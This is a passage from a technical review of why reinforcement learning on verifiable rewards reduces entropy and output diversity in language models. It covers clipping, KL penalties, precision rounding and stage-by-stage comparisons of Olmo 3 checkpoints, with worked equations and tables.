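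The two papers disagree about instruction-tuned models, which gained little or got worse in Zhang and colleagues' experiments. The choice of training problems may partly explain this, since Prabhudesai and colleagues mostly trained on the problems they tested on, but neither paper isolates the cause. Both sets of results fit the explanation that rewarding certainty helps as long as the policy's more certain responses are more often right, but cannot correct the policy when they are wrong. Entropy falls in much the same way in either case, so the decision to stop training must depend on accuracy on held-out problems.

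### When token entropy rises and answer entropy falls

*The Invisible Leash* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) reports token entropy and answer entropy for several published models and the models they were trained from, averaged over five mathematics benchmarks with 32 samples per problem.

| Starting model → trained model | Accuracy | Token entropy | Answer entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-1.5B → ProRL-1.5B | 54.5% → 65.4% | 0.44 → 0.52 | 1.30 → 0.66 |
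| Qwen2.5-32B → DAPO-32B | 43.0% → 61.3% | 0.18 → 0.29 | 1.61 → 0.61 |
| DeepSeek-7B → AceReason-7B | 69.2% → 75.2% | 0.37 → 0.23 | 0.75 → 0.50 |
| DeepSeek-7B → Skywork-OR1-7B | 69.2% → 74.7% | 0.37 → 0.16 | 0.75 → 0.54 |
| DeepSeek-14B → AceReason-14B | 75.4% → 79.6% | 0.33 → 0.14 | 0.54 → 0.38 |

Answer entropy fell in every case, while token entropy rose for ProRL and DAPO. Both recipes include techniques to prevent entropy collapse. Models can also rank differently on the two metrics. For example, Skywork has lower token entropy than AceReason-7B but slightly higher answer entropy.

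Wu and colleagues suggest that token entropy may be higher because longer reasoning has more points where the text can branch. This explanation fits DAPO, where the average response grew from about 1,400 tokens to 5,000, but not ProRL, where responses shrank from about 10,400 tokens to 6,500.

They interpret the fall in answer entropy as a collapse onto fewer solutions. But when a problem has one right answer, answer entropy splits into two parts:

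$$H_{\text{ans}} = h(p) + (1-p)\,H_{\text{wrong}}$$

Here $p$ is the success rate, $h(p) = -p\ln p - (1-p)\ln(1-p)$ is the uncertainty about whether the answer is right, and $H_{\text{wrong}}$ is the entropy among wrong answers. If $H_{\text{wrong}}$ stays at 2 nats and $p$ rises from 0.5 to 0.9, answer entropy falls from 1.69 to 0.53 nats only because the policy is right more often. Separately reporting $H_{\text{wrong}}$ and a measure of diversity among correct solutions would show what else has changed.

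A separate experiment in the same paper gives stronger evidence of narrowing. The researchers counted the problems each model solved at least once in 1,024 to 16,384 attempts, depending on the benchmark. A later version of ProRL solved 48 problems that its starting model did not, but failed on 175 that the starting model had solved. Chance alone would produce some differences in both directions, but not such a large imbalance. The trained model may still be able to solve the 175 problems, but too rarely for a correct answer to appear in that many attempts.

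This kind of loss can set in late. Wu and colleagues also followed DAPO training of the 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model for 300 steps. On OlympiadBench, pass@256 fell by only 1.5 points in the first 120 steps, from 88.0% to 86.5%, then by another 6.8 points in the next 180. It did not change on AMC 2023, an easier benchmark, so an early check there would have missed the decline.

### Entropy within a single problem

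Hard problems tend to have both higher entropy and lower accuracy, so the two can be correlated across problems even if entropy does not help predict which attempts at a given problem will succeed. Testing whether it does requires comparing attempts at the same problem.

Averaging entropy over a whole response also hides where the uncertainty is. *Reasoning with Exploration* (2025) found higher entropy at words that connect steps, such as "because" and "however", and where a model checks or corrects its work. It treats these as signs of exploration. *EDIS* (2026) argues that patterns over time help separate correct from incorrect reasoning, so it uses the full sequence of token entropies instead of the average.

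Yeo, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Surprising Success, Repeated Failure*, tested what happens when a policy restarts from a point of high or low entropy. For each of two Qwen3 base models, they chose 20 moderately difficult mathematics problems, with two correct and two incorrect responses to each. In every response, they picked one high-entropy and one low-entropy stretch of 32 tokens, matched for position, and sampled 64 new continuations from the text before each stretch.

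| Model | Original response | Success after restarting at low entropy | Success after restarting at high entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | Correct | 57.8% | 39.0% |
| Qwen3-4B | Incorrect | 7.0% | 16.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | Correct | 62.5% | 41.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | Incorrect | 3.2% | 15.9% |

Low entropy at a point in the text means that the policy is likely to continue in a similar way if sampled again, whether or not the original continuation was right. New continuations from low-entropy points overlapped much more in their first 32 tokens than those from high-entropy points (28–30%, against 4–7%). Their outcomes were also more likely to match the original, both when the original was correct and when it was incorrect. With only 20 problems per model, the exact percentages are uncertain, but the direction was the same for both models.

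*ExTra* took 600 unfinished solutions to hard problems and compared the mean token entropy of the text so far with the chance that a continuation would reach the right answer. The within-problem correlation was −0.229 ($p = 0.002$), so unfinished solutions with lower entropy were somewhat more likely to lead to the right answer. This does not contradict the finding that incorrect responses are easier to rescue at high-entropy points, because *ExTra* averages entropy over everything written so far, while Yeo and colleagues used the entropy of the stretch that came next.

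The correlation is also weak. Squaring it gives 0.05, so entropy accounts for about 5% of the variation. Entropy had the strongest correlation of 21 candidate measures, and picking the strongest of many tends to exaggerate its strength. Multiplying the p-value by 21, a strict correction for testing that many measures, gives 0.04. Mean entropy may help choose which unfinished solutions to continue, but it is far too imprecise to judge whether any one of them is right.

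### What the curves may mean

A change in entropy is hard to interpret unless the prompts, response lengths and sampling settings have stayed comparable. Pass@1 on held-out problems is a better measure of success than training reward, which can improve much more than test accuracy. When Jin and colleagues made more updates from each batch, training reward rose but mean accuracy on the mathematics benchmarks improved by less than one point.

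| Token entropy | Held-out pass@1 | What it may mean | What to measure next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falls | Rises | The policy is making fewer mistakes, and may also be losing correct alternatives | Diversity among a fixed number of correct samples; pass@k at several values of $k$ |
| Falls | Flat | The policy is becoming more certain without learning more, or most groups now have identical rewards | Share of rollout groups with both successes and failures; pass@k |
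| Falls | Falls | The policy is becoming confident in wrong answers, or the reward no longer matches the task | Training reward against held-out accuracy; a sample of high-probability wrong answers |
| Steady | Rises | The policy is improving without losing token entropy, though its methods may still be narrowing | Diversity among correct samples |
| Rises | Rises | The policy is exploring usefully, or is wording the same methods in more ways | Number of approaches among correct samples; answer entropy |
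| Rises | Flat | The extra variety is in wording or in mistakes | Diversity among correct outputs and among all outputs |
| Rises | Falls | Sampling is becoming too random, or training is unstable | Accuracy at a lower temperature; share of responses that reach the length cap; a sample of the text |
| Rises while answer entropy falls | Rises | The policy reaches the same answers by more varied text | Entropy among wrong answers; number of approaches among correct samples |

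## Finding why diversity falls

A policy can lose diversity for several reasons, and the remedies differ. Some causes come from the training objective and would remain even without software bugs, while others come from settings that an engineer can quickly change.

Average token entropy may fall just because the model succeeds more often, without any of the causes above. In *Not All Entropy Is Equal*, Yu, Li and Wu (2026) trained two Qwen2.5 models with six RLVR algorithms and measured token entropy separately for successful and failed trajectories. Failed trajectories had higher entropy at all 12 checkpoints they compared, and clearly higher entropy at 10 of the 12 when they compared only questions with enough of both outcomes. If failed trajectories average 0.4 nats per token and successful ones 0.2, raising the success rate from 40% to 80% lowers the overall average from 0.32 to 0.24,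 even though neither group's average has changed. Only a fall within the groups, or among correct solutions, needs another explanation.

### An objective with no preference among correct answers

Take one prompt, and let $\mathcal{Y}^+$ be the set of correct outputs. With a reward of 1 for a correct output and 0 otherwise, the expected reward is

$$J(\pi) = \sum_{y \in \mathcal{Y}^+} \pi(y \mid x)$$

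This is a sum of probabilities of distinct outputs, so it cannot exceed 1, and it equals 1 exactly when the policy puts all its probability on correct outputs. Every such policy is therefore optimal, whether it always writes the same solution or spreads its probability across a thousand. Lochab, Li and Zhang (2026) state this as a theorem in *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* and note that GRPO doesn't distinguish between these policies either, because all correct trajectories in a rollout group get the same advantage.

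All optimal policies score equally on the objective, however varied their solutions are, so the objective allows diversity to collapse but doesn't cause the collapse. Something else must determine which of these policies training reaches. The theorem also requires the rewards for correct solutions to be exactly equal. A length penalty or formatting bonus makes them unequal, and the objective then favours some correct solutions over others.

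### How the leading answer pulls ahead

Suppose a policy gives two correct answers with probabilities 0.3 and 0.2, and a wrong one with probability 0.5. Each answer $i$ has its own logit $z_i$, the raw score that the softmax turns into a probability. The gradient of the expected reward is

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial z_i} = p_i\,(r_i - J) = p_i A_i$$

The expected reward is 0.5, so both correct answers have an advantage of 0.5. With a step size of $\eta$, the update raises their logits by $0.15\eta$ and $0.10\eta$. Both answers are equally right, but the more common one gains more, because its own probability multiplies its advantage. For two correct answers, the log of their ratio grows at the rate

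$$\frac{d}{dt}\ln\frac{p_1}{p_2} = (1-J)(p_1 - p_2)$$

Following these updates in very small steps gives:

| Success rate | Answer 1 | Answer 2 | Ratio | PCMD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.300 | 0.200 | 1.5 | 0.48 |
| 90% | 0.623 | 0.277 | 2.2 | 0.43 |
| 99% | 0.819 | 0.171 | 4.8 | 0.29 |
| 99.9% | 0.927 | 0.072 | 12.8 | 0.13 |

*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (Sinha, Elango and Liu, 2026) derives the general form of this rule and concludes that the ratio grows exponentially and collapse is inevitable. The claim of exponential growth is too strong for equal rewards, because it requires a constant advantage. Here the advantage is the failure rate, which shrinks towards zero as the policy improves. Most of the narrowing in the table happens after the success rate passes 90%. This later narrowing is also slow in practice, because at 99% success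 about 92% of groups of eight are entirely correct and produce no update.

Sinha and colleagues also tested GRPO on a small grid with four equally rewarded regions. Even with an entropy bonus, the policy put most of its probability on one of them.

How much the leader gains on the other correct answer depends on the kind of update as well as the objective. A natural-gradient step measures its size by the change in the distribution rather than in the logits, and here it adds $\eta A_i$ to each logit. The logits of both correct answers then rise by $0.5\eta$, so their probability ratio stays at 1.5 even though the objective is the same. Real training matches neither the plain-gradient nor the natural-gradient case exactly, because a language model has no separate logit for each answer and its optimiser rescales the gradient. The leader's rate of gain therefore has to be measured.

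Random sampling also reduces diversity. Two equally likely correct answers would stay equally likely under the exact gradient, but a group of eight samples rarely contains them in equal numbers. Lochab and colleagues simulated GRPO training on a small policy with three correct answers that started out equally likely. The policy still collapsed onto one of them, and which one depended on chance in the early samples.

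In the two-answer example, the answer with probability 0.2 is missing from 17% of groups of eight. GRPO's advantages sum to zero within a group, so in this simple model the missing answer's logit does not change. The other correct answer's logit rises if the group contains both successes and failures. d'Aliberti and colleagues show that the expected gradient for a solution mode approaches zero as the mode becomes rare.

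Lochab and colleagues call the loss of a solution irreversible once its probability is far below one over the group size. This claim holds better for their simulation than for a language model, which shares its parameters across problems. A method that the model has stopped sampling on one problem may still earn rewards on another, and the resulting updates can make it more likely on both.

### When an update lowers entropy

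The same kind of calculation shows which updates lower token entropy. Suppose an update changes the logits at one position by small amounts $\Delta z_v$. The probability of token $v$ then changes by $\Delta p_v \approx p_v(\Delta z_v - \mathbb{E}[\Delta z])$, where the average uses the current probabilities. The entropy is $h = -\sum_v p_v \ln p_v$, and the probability changes sum to zero, so

$$\Delta h \approx -\sum_v \Delta p_v \ln p_v = -\sum_v p_v\,(\Delta z_v - \mathbb{E}[\Delta z]) \ln p_v = -\operatorname{Cov}(\ln p,\ \Delta z)$$

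The covariance is positive, and entropy falls, when the tokens whose logits rise most tend to be those that were already likely. For a natural-gradient step, $\Delta z = \eta A$, so the entropy change takes the form $-\eta \operatorname{Cov}(\ln p, A)$. For the ordinary policy gradient, $\Delta z = \eta\,pA$, so it takes the form $-\eta \operatorname{Cov}(\ln p, pA)$. Cui and colleagues used these rules to explain entropy collapse.

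For three actions with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the entropy is 0.898 nats. If exactly one action earns a reward of 1, entropy changes by these multiples of the step size:

| Rewarded action | Probability | Natural gradient | Policy gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.6 | −0.23 | −0.08 |
| Second | 0.3 | +0.09 | +0.06 |
| Third | 0.1 | +0.14 | +0.02 |

Rewarding the most probable action lowers entropy, while rewarding a rare one raises it. In the natural-gradient column, the change in entropy switches sign at a probability of $e^{-h}$, here 0.41. *On the Entropy Dynamics in Reinforcement Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) derives the same threshold for raising a single token's logit. Rewarding the rarest action raises entropy much less under the policy gradient than under the natural gradient, because the policy gradient scales that action's update by 0.1.

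Training usually lowers entropy because likely tokens tend to have high advantages, as Cao and colleagues observe. In *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning*, Petrenko, Lipkin and colleagues (2026) similarly argue that if the starting model's likely choices are usually right, rewarding right answers sharpens its existing distribution. They also derive a more general rule that, unlike the simple version, accounts for shared parameters, through which raising one token's probability can raise or lower the probabilities of others.

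Yu and colleagues tested the covariance rule on changes between neighbouring checkpoints. When they excluded failed training, the rule correctly predicted the direction of the entropy change 95.5% of the time. If entropy nearly always fell, though, always predicting a fall would do almost as well. The rule is also close to a mathematical identity when $\Delta z$ is the actual change in the logits. The versions that use advantages are less certain to hold in a real run, because clipping, the optimiser and shared parameters all affect how the advantages change the logits.

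### Positive advantages and decision tokens

Jin and colleagues trace entropy collapse to tokens with positive advantages. In the three-action example, a positive advantage that raises the sampled action's logit by a small amount $\varepsilon$ lowers entropy by $0.098\varepsilon$ on average over samples, because the sampled action is usually the most probable one. Lowering the sampled action's logit by the same amount raises average entropy by $0.098\varepsilon$.

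In the experiment, Qwen2.5-Math-7B started with an entropy of about 0.37 nats per token. Entropy fell to 0.015 when training used only tokens with non-negative advantages, close to the 0.018 under ordinary GRPO, and rose to 0.88 when it used only tokens with non-positive advantages. Average accuracy on the mathematics benchmarks was 42.3% and 42.7% in these two runs, against 45.0% for ordinary GRPO. The positive updates remove entropy, but they still seem useful, since the most accurate of the three runs used both kinds of update.

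Entropy is also spread unevenly over the text. Park, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning*, followed a three-billion-parameter Qwen model during training on GSM8K. The most likely token had a probability of at least 0.99 at 63% of positions before training and at 86% after 360 steps. Such positions have almost no entropy to lose, so most of any large fall in entropy must come from the other positions.

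Jang, Lee and Kim (2026), in *A Few Bad Apples Spoil the Bunch*, argue that collapse begins when the policy becomes overconfident at a small number of decision points. When they applied a KL penalty to only about 5% of tokens, chosen by a score for this risk, reasoning stayed diverse and benchmark performance improved. This shows that acting on a few tokens can be enough to preserve diversity, though it doesn't by itself show that the collapse started at those tokens.

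In *Beyond the 80/20 Rule* (2025), training on only the 80% of tokens with the lowest entropy significantly reduced overall entropy and hurt performance, while training on the other 20% did as well as training on all tokens, or better. The positions that lose entropy may therefore differ from those whose updates cause the drop, since updates at predictable positions can change shared parameters and make the policy more certain at a decision point elsewhere.

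### Clipping

When GRPO makes several updates from one batch of trajectories, clipping limits how far they can move the policy. The algorithm computes the ratio of each token's new probability to its old one. A token with a positive advantage stops contributing to the update once this ratio exceeds an upper limit, usually 1.2, and a token with a negative advantage stops contributing once the ratio falls below a lower limit, usually 0.8.

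The upper limit mostly affects rare tokens. A token with a probability of 0.01 reaches it at 0.012, but a token at 0.9 would reach it only at 1.08, which is impossible. Clipping at the top therefore limits how much the probability of a promising rare token can rise without limiting the most likely token, and entropy falls. Clipping at the bottom stops training from lowering a rare token's probability further once it has fallen from 0.01 to 0.008, which keeps entropy higher.

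This is what Park and colleagues mean by their title. Their "clip-high" is the act of clipping at the upper limit. The "Clip-Higher" technique from DAPO raises that limit, so that less clipping happens there and entropy is preserved. The two findings agree, although the names suggest the opposite. To add to the confusion, the "Clip-Lower" run of Jin and colleagues moved the lower limit further down, which weakened the clipping that preserves entropy. Their results are easier to read from the limits themselves:

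| Name | Lower limit | Upper limit | Final entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 0.80 | 1.20 | 0.018 |
| Clip-Higher | 0.80 | 1.28 | 0.539 |
| Clip-Lower | 0.72 | 1.20 | 0.016 |
| Clip-Tighter | 0.88 | 1.20 | 0.047 |
| Clip-Free | none | none | 0.067 |

The difference between 0.016 and 0.018 is too small to mean much, but raising the upper limit clearly had an effect. Entropy was also higher with no clipping than with the default, which suggests that clipping at the default limits reduces entropy on balance.

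Park and colleagues isolated the effect of clipping by using random rewards, which give the model nothing to learn. Without clipping, these updates leave entropy unchanged on average. With the default clipping limits, entropy fell in Qwen, Llama and Olmo models. The researchers also copied a model and its optimiser state after one update, then made the second update on each copy with different clipping settings. Clipping at the upper limit lowered entropy by about 0.0016 nats in that update, and clipping at the lower limit raised it by about 0.0005 nats.

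The proof covers a simplified single step and assumes that one token at each position has nearly all the probability. The assumption matters because random rewards left entropy roughly constant in a freshly initialised model, whose distributions are almost uniform.

Clipping is at most part of the cause of falling entropy. Removing the upper clipping limit made entropy rise when rewards were random, but entropy still fell when rewards were real. The remaining fall fits the covariance rule, since real rewards reinforce tokens that were already likely.

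### Repeated updates, narrow data and rounding

More updates per batch make entropy change faster in whichever direction it is already moving. In Jin and colleagues' default runs, final entropy was 0.118 with one update per batch, 0.023 with two and 0.018 with four. With the raised upper limit, entropy rose, and extra updates made it rise faster. Petrenko and colleagues likewise found that GRPO lost nearly 90% of its entropy, while RLOO lost considerably less. RLOO compares each trajectory with the average of the others in its group and, in their set-up, makes only one update per batch. GRPO also divides advantages by their standard deviation, but this probably doesn't explain the gap, because a variant without the division behaved much like GRPO.

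Entropy also falls faster when the training data are narrow. Jin and colleagues compared random subsets of a mathematics dataset with less diverse subsets of the same size, which they built by clustering. The less diverse subsets gave lower entropy at every size but one. Smaller subsets also lowered entropy but hardly reduced accuracy. Training on about 600 problems gave results comparable to training on the full 17,000, so good accuracy does not show that the data were varied enough.

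Low numerical precision can also contribute to the fall in diversity. Many training systems round log-probabilities to BF16, a low-precision 16-bit number format, before computing the ratios used for clipping. Petrenko and colleagues prove that this rounding inflates the ratio on average. They found that tokens reached the upper clipping limit more often and the lower limit less often than at full precision, and both changes favour lower entropy.

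The average inflation seems too small to explain much. BF16 numbers between 4 and 8 are about 0.03 apart, so for a log-probability near −5 the average bias is well under 0.1%, while the clipping limit is 20% away. The measured change in clipping and the test on AppWorld, a benchmark in which an agent completes tasks by using apps, are better evidence than the theorem. In that test, the entropy of a DAPO run rose instead of collapsing after the rounding was removed and training was switched to FP16, a more precise 16-bit format. FP16 also brings the sampler's and trainer's probabilities closer together, so the test doesn't show how much of the change came from clipping.

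### What a KL penalty aims for

The last suspect is the KL penalty, which many people add to preserve diversity. It comes in two directions:

$$\text{reverse: } \sum_y \pi(y)\ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} \qquad\qquad \text{forward: } \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\ln\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}{\pi(y)}$$

The reverse penalty averages over what the policy produces, while the forward penalty averages over what the reference model produces. In the two-answer example, the reference model's probabilities are 0.3, 0.2 and 0.5. Suppose the trained policy's are 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01. Lowering the second answer's probability from 0.01 to 0.0001 and giving the difference to the first answer adds only 0.05 to the reverse penalty but 0.92 to the forward penalty.

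This is why people often describe reverse KL as seeking a single mode and forward KL as covering them all. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, argue that this intuition comes from fitting distributions that are too simple, such as one bell curve to data with two peaks. A language model can represent both peaks, so what matters is the distribution at which the penalised objective is highest. With reverse KL and a penalty of strength $\beta$, that distribution is

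$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{R(y)/\beta}$$

*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* reads such a penalty as Bayesian updating, in which the reference model acts as the prior and the reward as the evidence. Dividing the formula for one output by the formula for another gives

$$\ln\frac{\pi^*(y_1)}{\pi^*(y_2)} = \ln\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2)} + \frac{R(y_1)-R(y_2)}{\beta}$$

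GX-Chen and colleagues conclude that common settings specify a target distribution with a single mode, so even perfect optimisation would make diversity collapse. Whether this conclusion holds depends on the rewards.

If two answers earn equal rewards, the last term vanishes and their ratio stays as it was in the reference model, whatever the strength of the penalty. The forward-KL optimum has a different formula but also preserves the ratio. For the two-answer example with $\beta = 0.1$:

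| | Answer 1 | Answer 2 | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.300 | 0.200 | 0.500 |
| Optimum with reverse KL | 0.600 | 0.400 | 0.00005 |
| Optimum with forward KL | 0.571 | 0.381 | 0.048 |

PCMD is 0.48 in every row. GX-Chen and colleagues call a target multimodal only if all high-reward outputs have high probability. If the reference model makes one correct answer 99 times as likely as another, the target does too, and in that sense it has a single mode. But the objective has only preserved the reference model's imbalance. With equal rewards, a policy whose correct answers are less diverse than the reference model's has moved away from this target, so the target cannot explain the loss of diversity. The penalty also pulls the ratio back towards 1.5, which works against the leading answer's advantage.

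The argument is much stronger when rewards are unequal. GX-Chen and colleagues calculate that at $\beta = 0.001$, a reward difference of 0.1 makes one output about $10^{43}$ times as likely as another with the same probability under the reference model. If the second answer earned a bonus of just 0.01 for being shorter, the reverse-KL target would make it about 14,700 times as likely as the first, although the first is more likely under the reference model. With forward KL it would be about 33 times as likely, so the direction of the KL penalty can matter more than GX-Chen and colleagues suggest. They also point out that GRPO implementations may have estimated the forward penalty when the reverse one was intended.

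A stronger penalty shifts the balance back towards the reference model. In one simulation, the rarer of two good regions had a reward of 1.0 and the more common one 0.75. The formula predicts that the rarer region becomes the more likely one in the target distribution when $\beta$ falls below about 0.13, and the trained policy made this switch between 0.15 and 0.10.

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) reaches the opposite conclusion, that a KL penalty prevents mode collapse, because the optimum gives every possible action a probability above zero. The mathematics is the same in both cases, but the definitions of collapse differ. An answer that appears once in 14,700 samples has a nonzero probability, but hardly anyone would see it.

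### Checks for a real run

All of these checks need a fixed set of prompts with several known solution modes, a few saved checkpoints and at least one stored batch with its log-probabilities. Several causes can act at once, so it is best to change one thing at a time, starting from the same checkpoint each time.

| Possible cause | Check | Result that points to it |
|---|---|---|
| The reward prefers one solution | Average the reward of correct samples within each mode | Modes earn different rewards; if they earn the same, the objective is indifferent |
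| The leading answer pulls ahead | Follow each mode's share of correct samples over several training seeds | The initial leader gains in most seeds, and the winner varies when modes start level |
| Rare modes receive no signal | Count the groups that contain each mode, then continue with larger groups | Rare modes are missing from most groups, and decline more slowly in larger ones |
| Advantages favour likely tokens | Make one update from a fresh batch and compute the covariance at each position | The covariance is mostly positive, and entropy falls although no clipping has occurred |
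| A few decision tokens dominate | Apply a KL penalty to the suspected tokens, and in a second run to an equal number of random ones | Entropy holds up much better in the first run |
| Clipping | Copy the model and optimiser state, then repeat a later update with each limit on and off | Entropy depends on which limit is active |
| Repeated updates | Make one update per batch, with the same total number of trajectories | Entropy falls more slowly |
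| Narrow training data | Train on equally large random and clustered sets of prompts | Entropy falls faster on the clustered set |
| Rounding | Recompute the stored batch's ratios at 32-bit precision | Many tokens cross a clipping limit only at 16-bit precision |
| The KL target | Compare the ratio of two modes in the policy and the reference model, allowing for any reward difference divided by $\beta$ | The policy's ratio is close to the one the formula predicts |

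## Comparing models before and after reinforcement learning

Many claims that reinforcement learning made a model less varied come from comparing finished models, and the result depends heavily on which model is the baseline. The final Olmo 3 Think model, for example, has 62% less semantic diversity than its base model. Diversity had already fallen by 62% after supervised fine-tuning, and it rose slightly during reinforcement learning, the last stage of training. Someone who compared only the base and final models might wrongly attribute the loss to reinforcement learning.

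### What to hold fixed

To attribute a change to reinforcement learning, the baseline must be the checkpoint where reinforcement learning began. The rules given earlier for comparing checkpoints, such as using matched prompts and reporting a separate figure for correct outputs, still apply. Measuring checkpoints from earlier training stages also shows how much each stage contributed to the total loss of entropy.

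Matched sampling settings may suit one model better than another, so Karouzos and colleagues checked how much the settings matter for Olmo 3. Moving the base model from its recommended temperature of 1.0 and top-p of 0.7 to the shared temperature of 0.6 and top-p of 0.95 lowered its average embedding distance by 11%, which is small compared with a fall of 62%. On one summarisation benchmark, the change raised the distance by 10%, presumably because the higher top-p cuts off less of the distribution's tail.

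The comparison must also cover the same part of each output. The Think models write out their reasoning before they answer, but the researchers removed this reasoning before measuring the outputs, so their results describe the variety of final responses. A model that reaches the same short answer through three different lines of reasoning would look uniform.

### Human-feedback training

*Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues, 2023) provided early evidence. As Karouzos and colleagues summarise it, the paper found that RLHF reduced diversity both per input (the variety among responses to one prompt) and across inputs (the variety among responses to different prompts). A model that opens every reply with one of the same ten phrases, whatever the topic, still has some diversity per input but very little across inputs. Tomihari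 (2026), in *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models*, cites the same paper as finding that RLHF improved performance on inputs unlike the training data.

Tomihari's own experiment, from January 2026, isolates the reinforcement learning stage. Tomihari took a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model that had already undergone supervised fine-tuning on instructions, then trained it using GRPO on scores from a reward model. The entropy of the first token of each response fell steadily over the epochs of training, and whole responses became more alike in meaning and style.

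The first token's distribution depends only on the prompt, so the context is the same for every checkpoint and computing the entropy requires no sampling. But first-token entropy is only one term in the chain rule for sequence entropy. A model that learns to begin every answer with "The" loses first-token entropy but may still vary the rest of the answer.

Tomihari attributes the fall in entropy to similarity between the model's internal representations of different texts. Their average cosine similarity was 0.61, so an update that makes a sampled token more likely in one context tends to do the same in others. After one epoch of training, first-token entropy was 1.52 with high-reward data and 2.44 with low-reward data. This difference only weakly supports the view that reinforcing successful samples drives the fall, because responses to prompts that earn high rewards may have had more predictable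 openings before training.

### Losses that begin in supervised fine-tuning

*Assessing Diversity Collapse in Reasoning* (Dang et al., 2025) reports that pass@k fell rapidly during supervised fine-tuning even as pass@1 improved, and that neither reinforcement learning nor self-improvement restored it. Dang and colleagues attribute the early drop to the model concentrating its probability on a single reasoning path and final answer for each question. Their work on GSM8K also showed pass@k falling during fine-tuning.

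Pass@k alone cannot confirm the part about reasoning paths. Dang and colleagues also estimated the best pass@k each model could achieve if its full distribution over final answers were known. The $k$ most likely answers could then replace $k$ random draws, which often repeat. Ordinary sampling fell well short of this optimum at different temperatures and with several ways of truncating the distribution, so the sampling method accounted for some of the missing success.

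Researchers who compared the model only before and after reinforcement learning would have missed this early drop. If they had compared the base model with the final model instead, they would have found the drop but might have attributed it to the wrong stage.

### Olmo 3, stage by stage

The Olmo 3 family includes a published checkpoint for every stage, which commercial developers rarely provide. Karouzos and colleagues used 13 of these checkpoints, all with seven billion parameters and all descended from the same base model:

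- **Think (three checkpoints):** SFT on about 2.3 million reasoning examples that two models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, had written; then DPO on about 200,000 pairs; then RLVR on about 105,000 prompts with no KL penalty.
- **Instruct (three checkpoints):** a second round of SFT, starting from the Think SFT checkpoint, on about 2.2 million examples from a wider range of sources and without reasoning traces; then DPO and the same kind of RLVR.
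- **RL-Zero (six checkpoints):** reinforcement learning applied directly to the base model, with rewards for mathematics, programming, following instructions or a general mixture.

The base model is the thirteenth. The 15 tasks covered summarisation, programming, mathematics, factual questions, instructions, fiction and contested topics. The table gives the average change in embedding distance at each stage, in percentage points of the base model's diversity.

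| Lineage | SFT | DPO | RL | Diversity retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93% |

In the Think lineage, supervised fine-tuning (SFT) caused most of the loss of diversity that people often attribute to reinforcement learning. SFT lowered diversity on all 15 tasks, by 45% to 80%. Karouzos and colleagues suspect that learning from only two teachers made the outputs uniform. This is plausible, but the comparison doesn't establish it because nobody trained the same model on examples from more teachers.

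The Instruct lineage shows that further SFT can restore diversity. The first round of SFT reduced diversity to 38% of the base model's level and the second raised it to 62%, which gives the net figure of −38. Some of this recovery may come from the broader data and some from retraining a model whose outputs had already narrowed. DPO then removed 23 points in Instruct but only 4 in Think, which had much less diversity left.

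The same caution applies to the reinforcement learning column. The Instruct model entered that stage with 39% of the base model's diversity, so a loss of five points was about an eighth of what remained. More than half of the total loss came from GSM8K, where diversity fell 37 points, compared with an average of about 2 points on the other 14 tasks.

To see whether reinforcement learning narrowed the correct answers, we can take the Instruct model immediately before and after that stage and look only at outputs that passed the check:

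| Task | Accuracy | Embedding distance among correct outputs |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school word problems) | 77% → 80% | 0.137 → 0.074 |
| MATH, algebra | 51% → 71% | 0.067 → 0.057 |
| MATH, geometry | 23% → 43% | 0.082 → 0.087 |
| HumanEval (short programs) | 73% → 81% | 0.095 → 0.091 |
| MBPP (short programs) | 33% → 38% | 0.059 → 0.058 |
| IFEval (checkable instructions) | 79% → 82% | 0.155 → 0.155 |

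The two largest gains in accuracy came with little change in diversity. The one large loss of diversity was on GSM8K, where accuracy rose by only 3 points. Very few GSM8K problems allow several approaches, so much of that loss was probably in how the model wrote its solutions. The geometry averages before and after training cover somewhat different problems, because more problems had at least two correct outputs after training.

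In the Think lineage, reinforcement learning increased diversity over all outputs on 13 of the 15 tasks, though several of the increases were tiny. Karouzos and colleagues suggest that a model already at its lowest diversity has room to explore. Reinforcement learning therefore does not always reduce diversity further, but here it restored only a small part of what SFT had removed.

### What the RL-only models show

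The RL-Zero models retained 93% of diversity, but they were also much less accurate than the Instruct and Think models. On GSM8K they scored between 50% and 61%, compared with 56% for the base model, 80% for Instruct and 93% for Think. Reinforcement learning barely changed their success rate on this task, so it is unsurprising that it barely changed their diversity.

Tasks on which an RL-only model clearly improved are more informative, and their results are mixed. The model trained to follow instructions improved from 45% to 60% on IFEval, and the distance between its correct outputs rose from 0.333 to 0.371. The longer-trained programming model improved from under 20% to about two-thirds on HumanEval, but the distance between its correct programs fell from 0.123 to 0.071. A measure based on the programs' syntax trees fell only from 0.590 to 0.576, so the size of the loss in diversity depends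 on the measure.

Karouzos and colleagues also propose that narrower rewards reduce diversity more, because the instruction-following model retained 99% of its diversity on average and the first programming model retained 88%. This pattern is tentative because there are so few models per reward. On Alpaca, a set of open-ended instructions, the first programming model's distance was 0.178, but the longer-trained programming model's was 0.314, almost the same as the base model's 0.319.

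### Removed errors and better outputs

Some of the diversity lost between the base and final models consisted of mistakes. Karouzos and colleagues estimate that removing errors accounted for about 17% of the loss on IFEval, 36–43% on the three mathematics benchmarks, 62% on MBPP and over 90% on HumanEval. The rest came from correct outputs becoming less varied.

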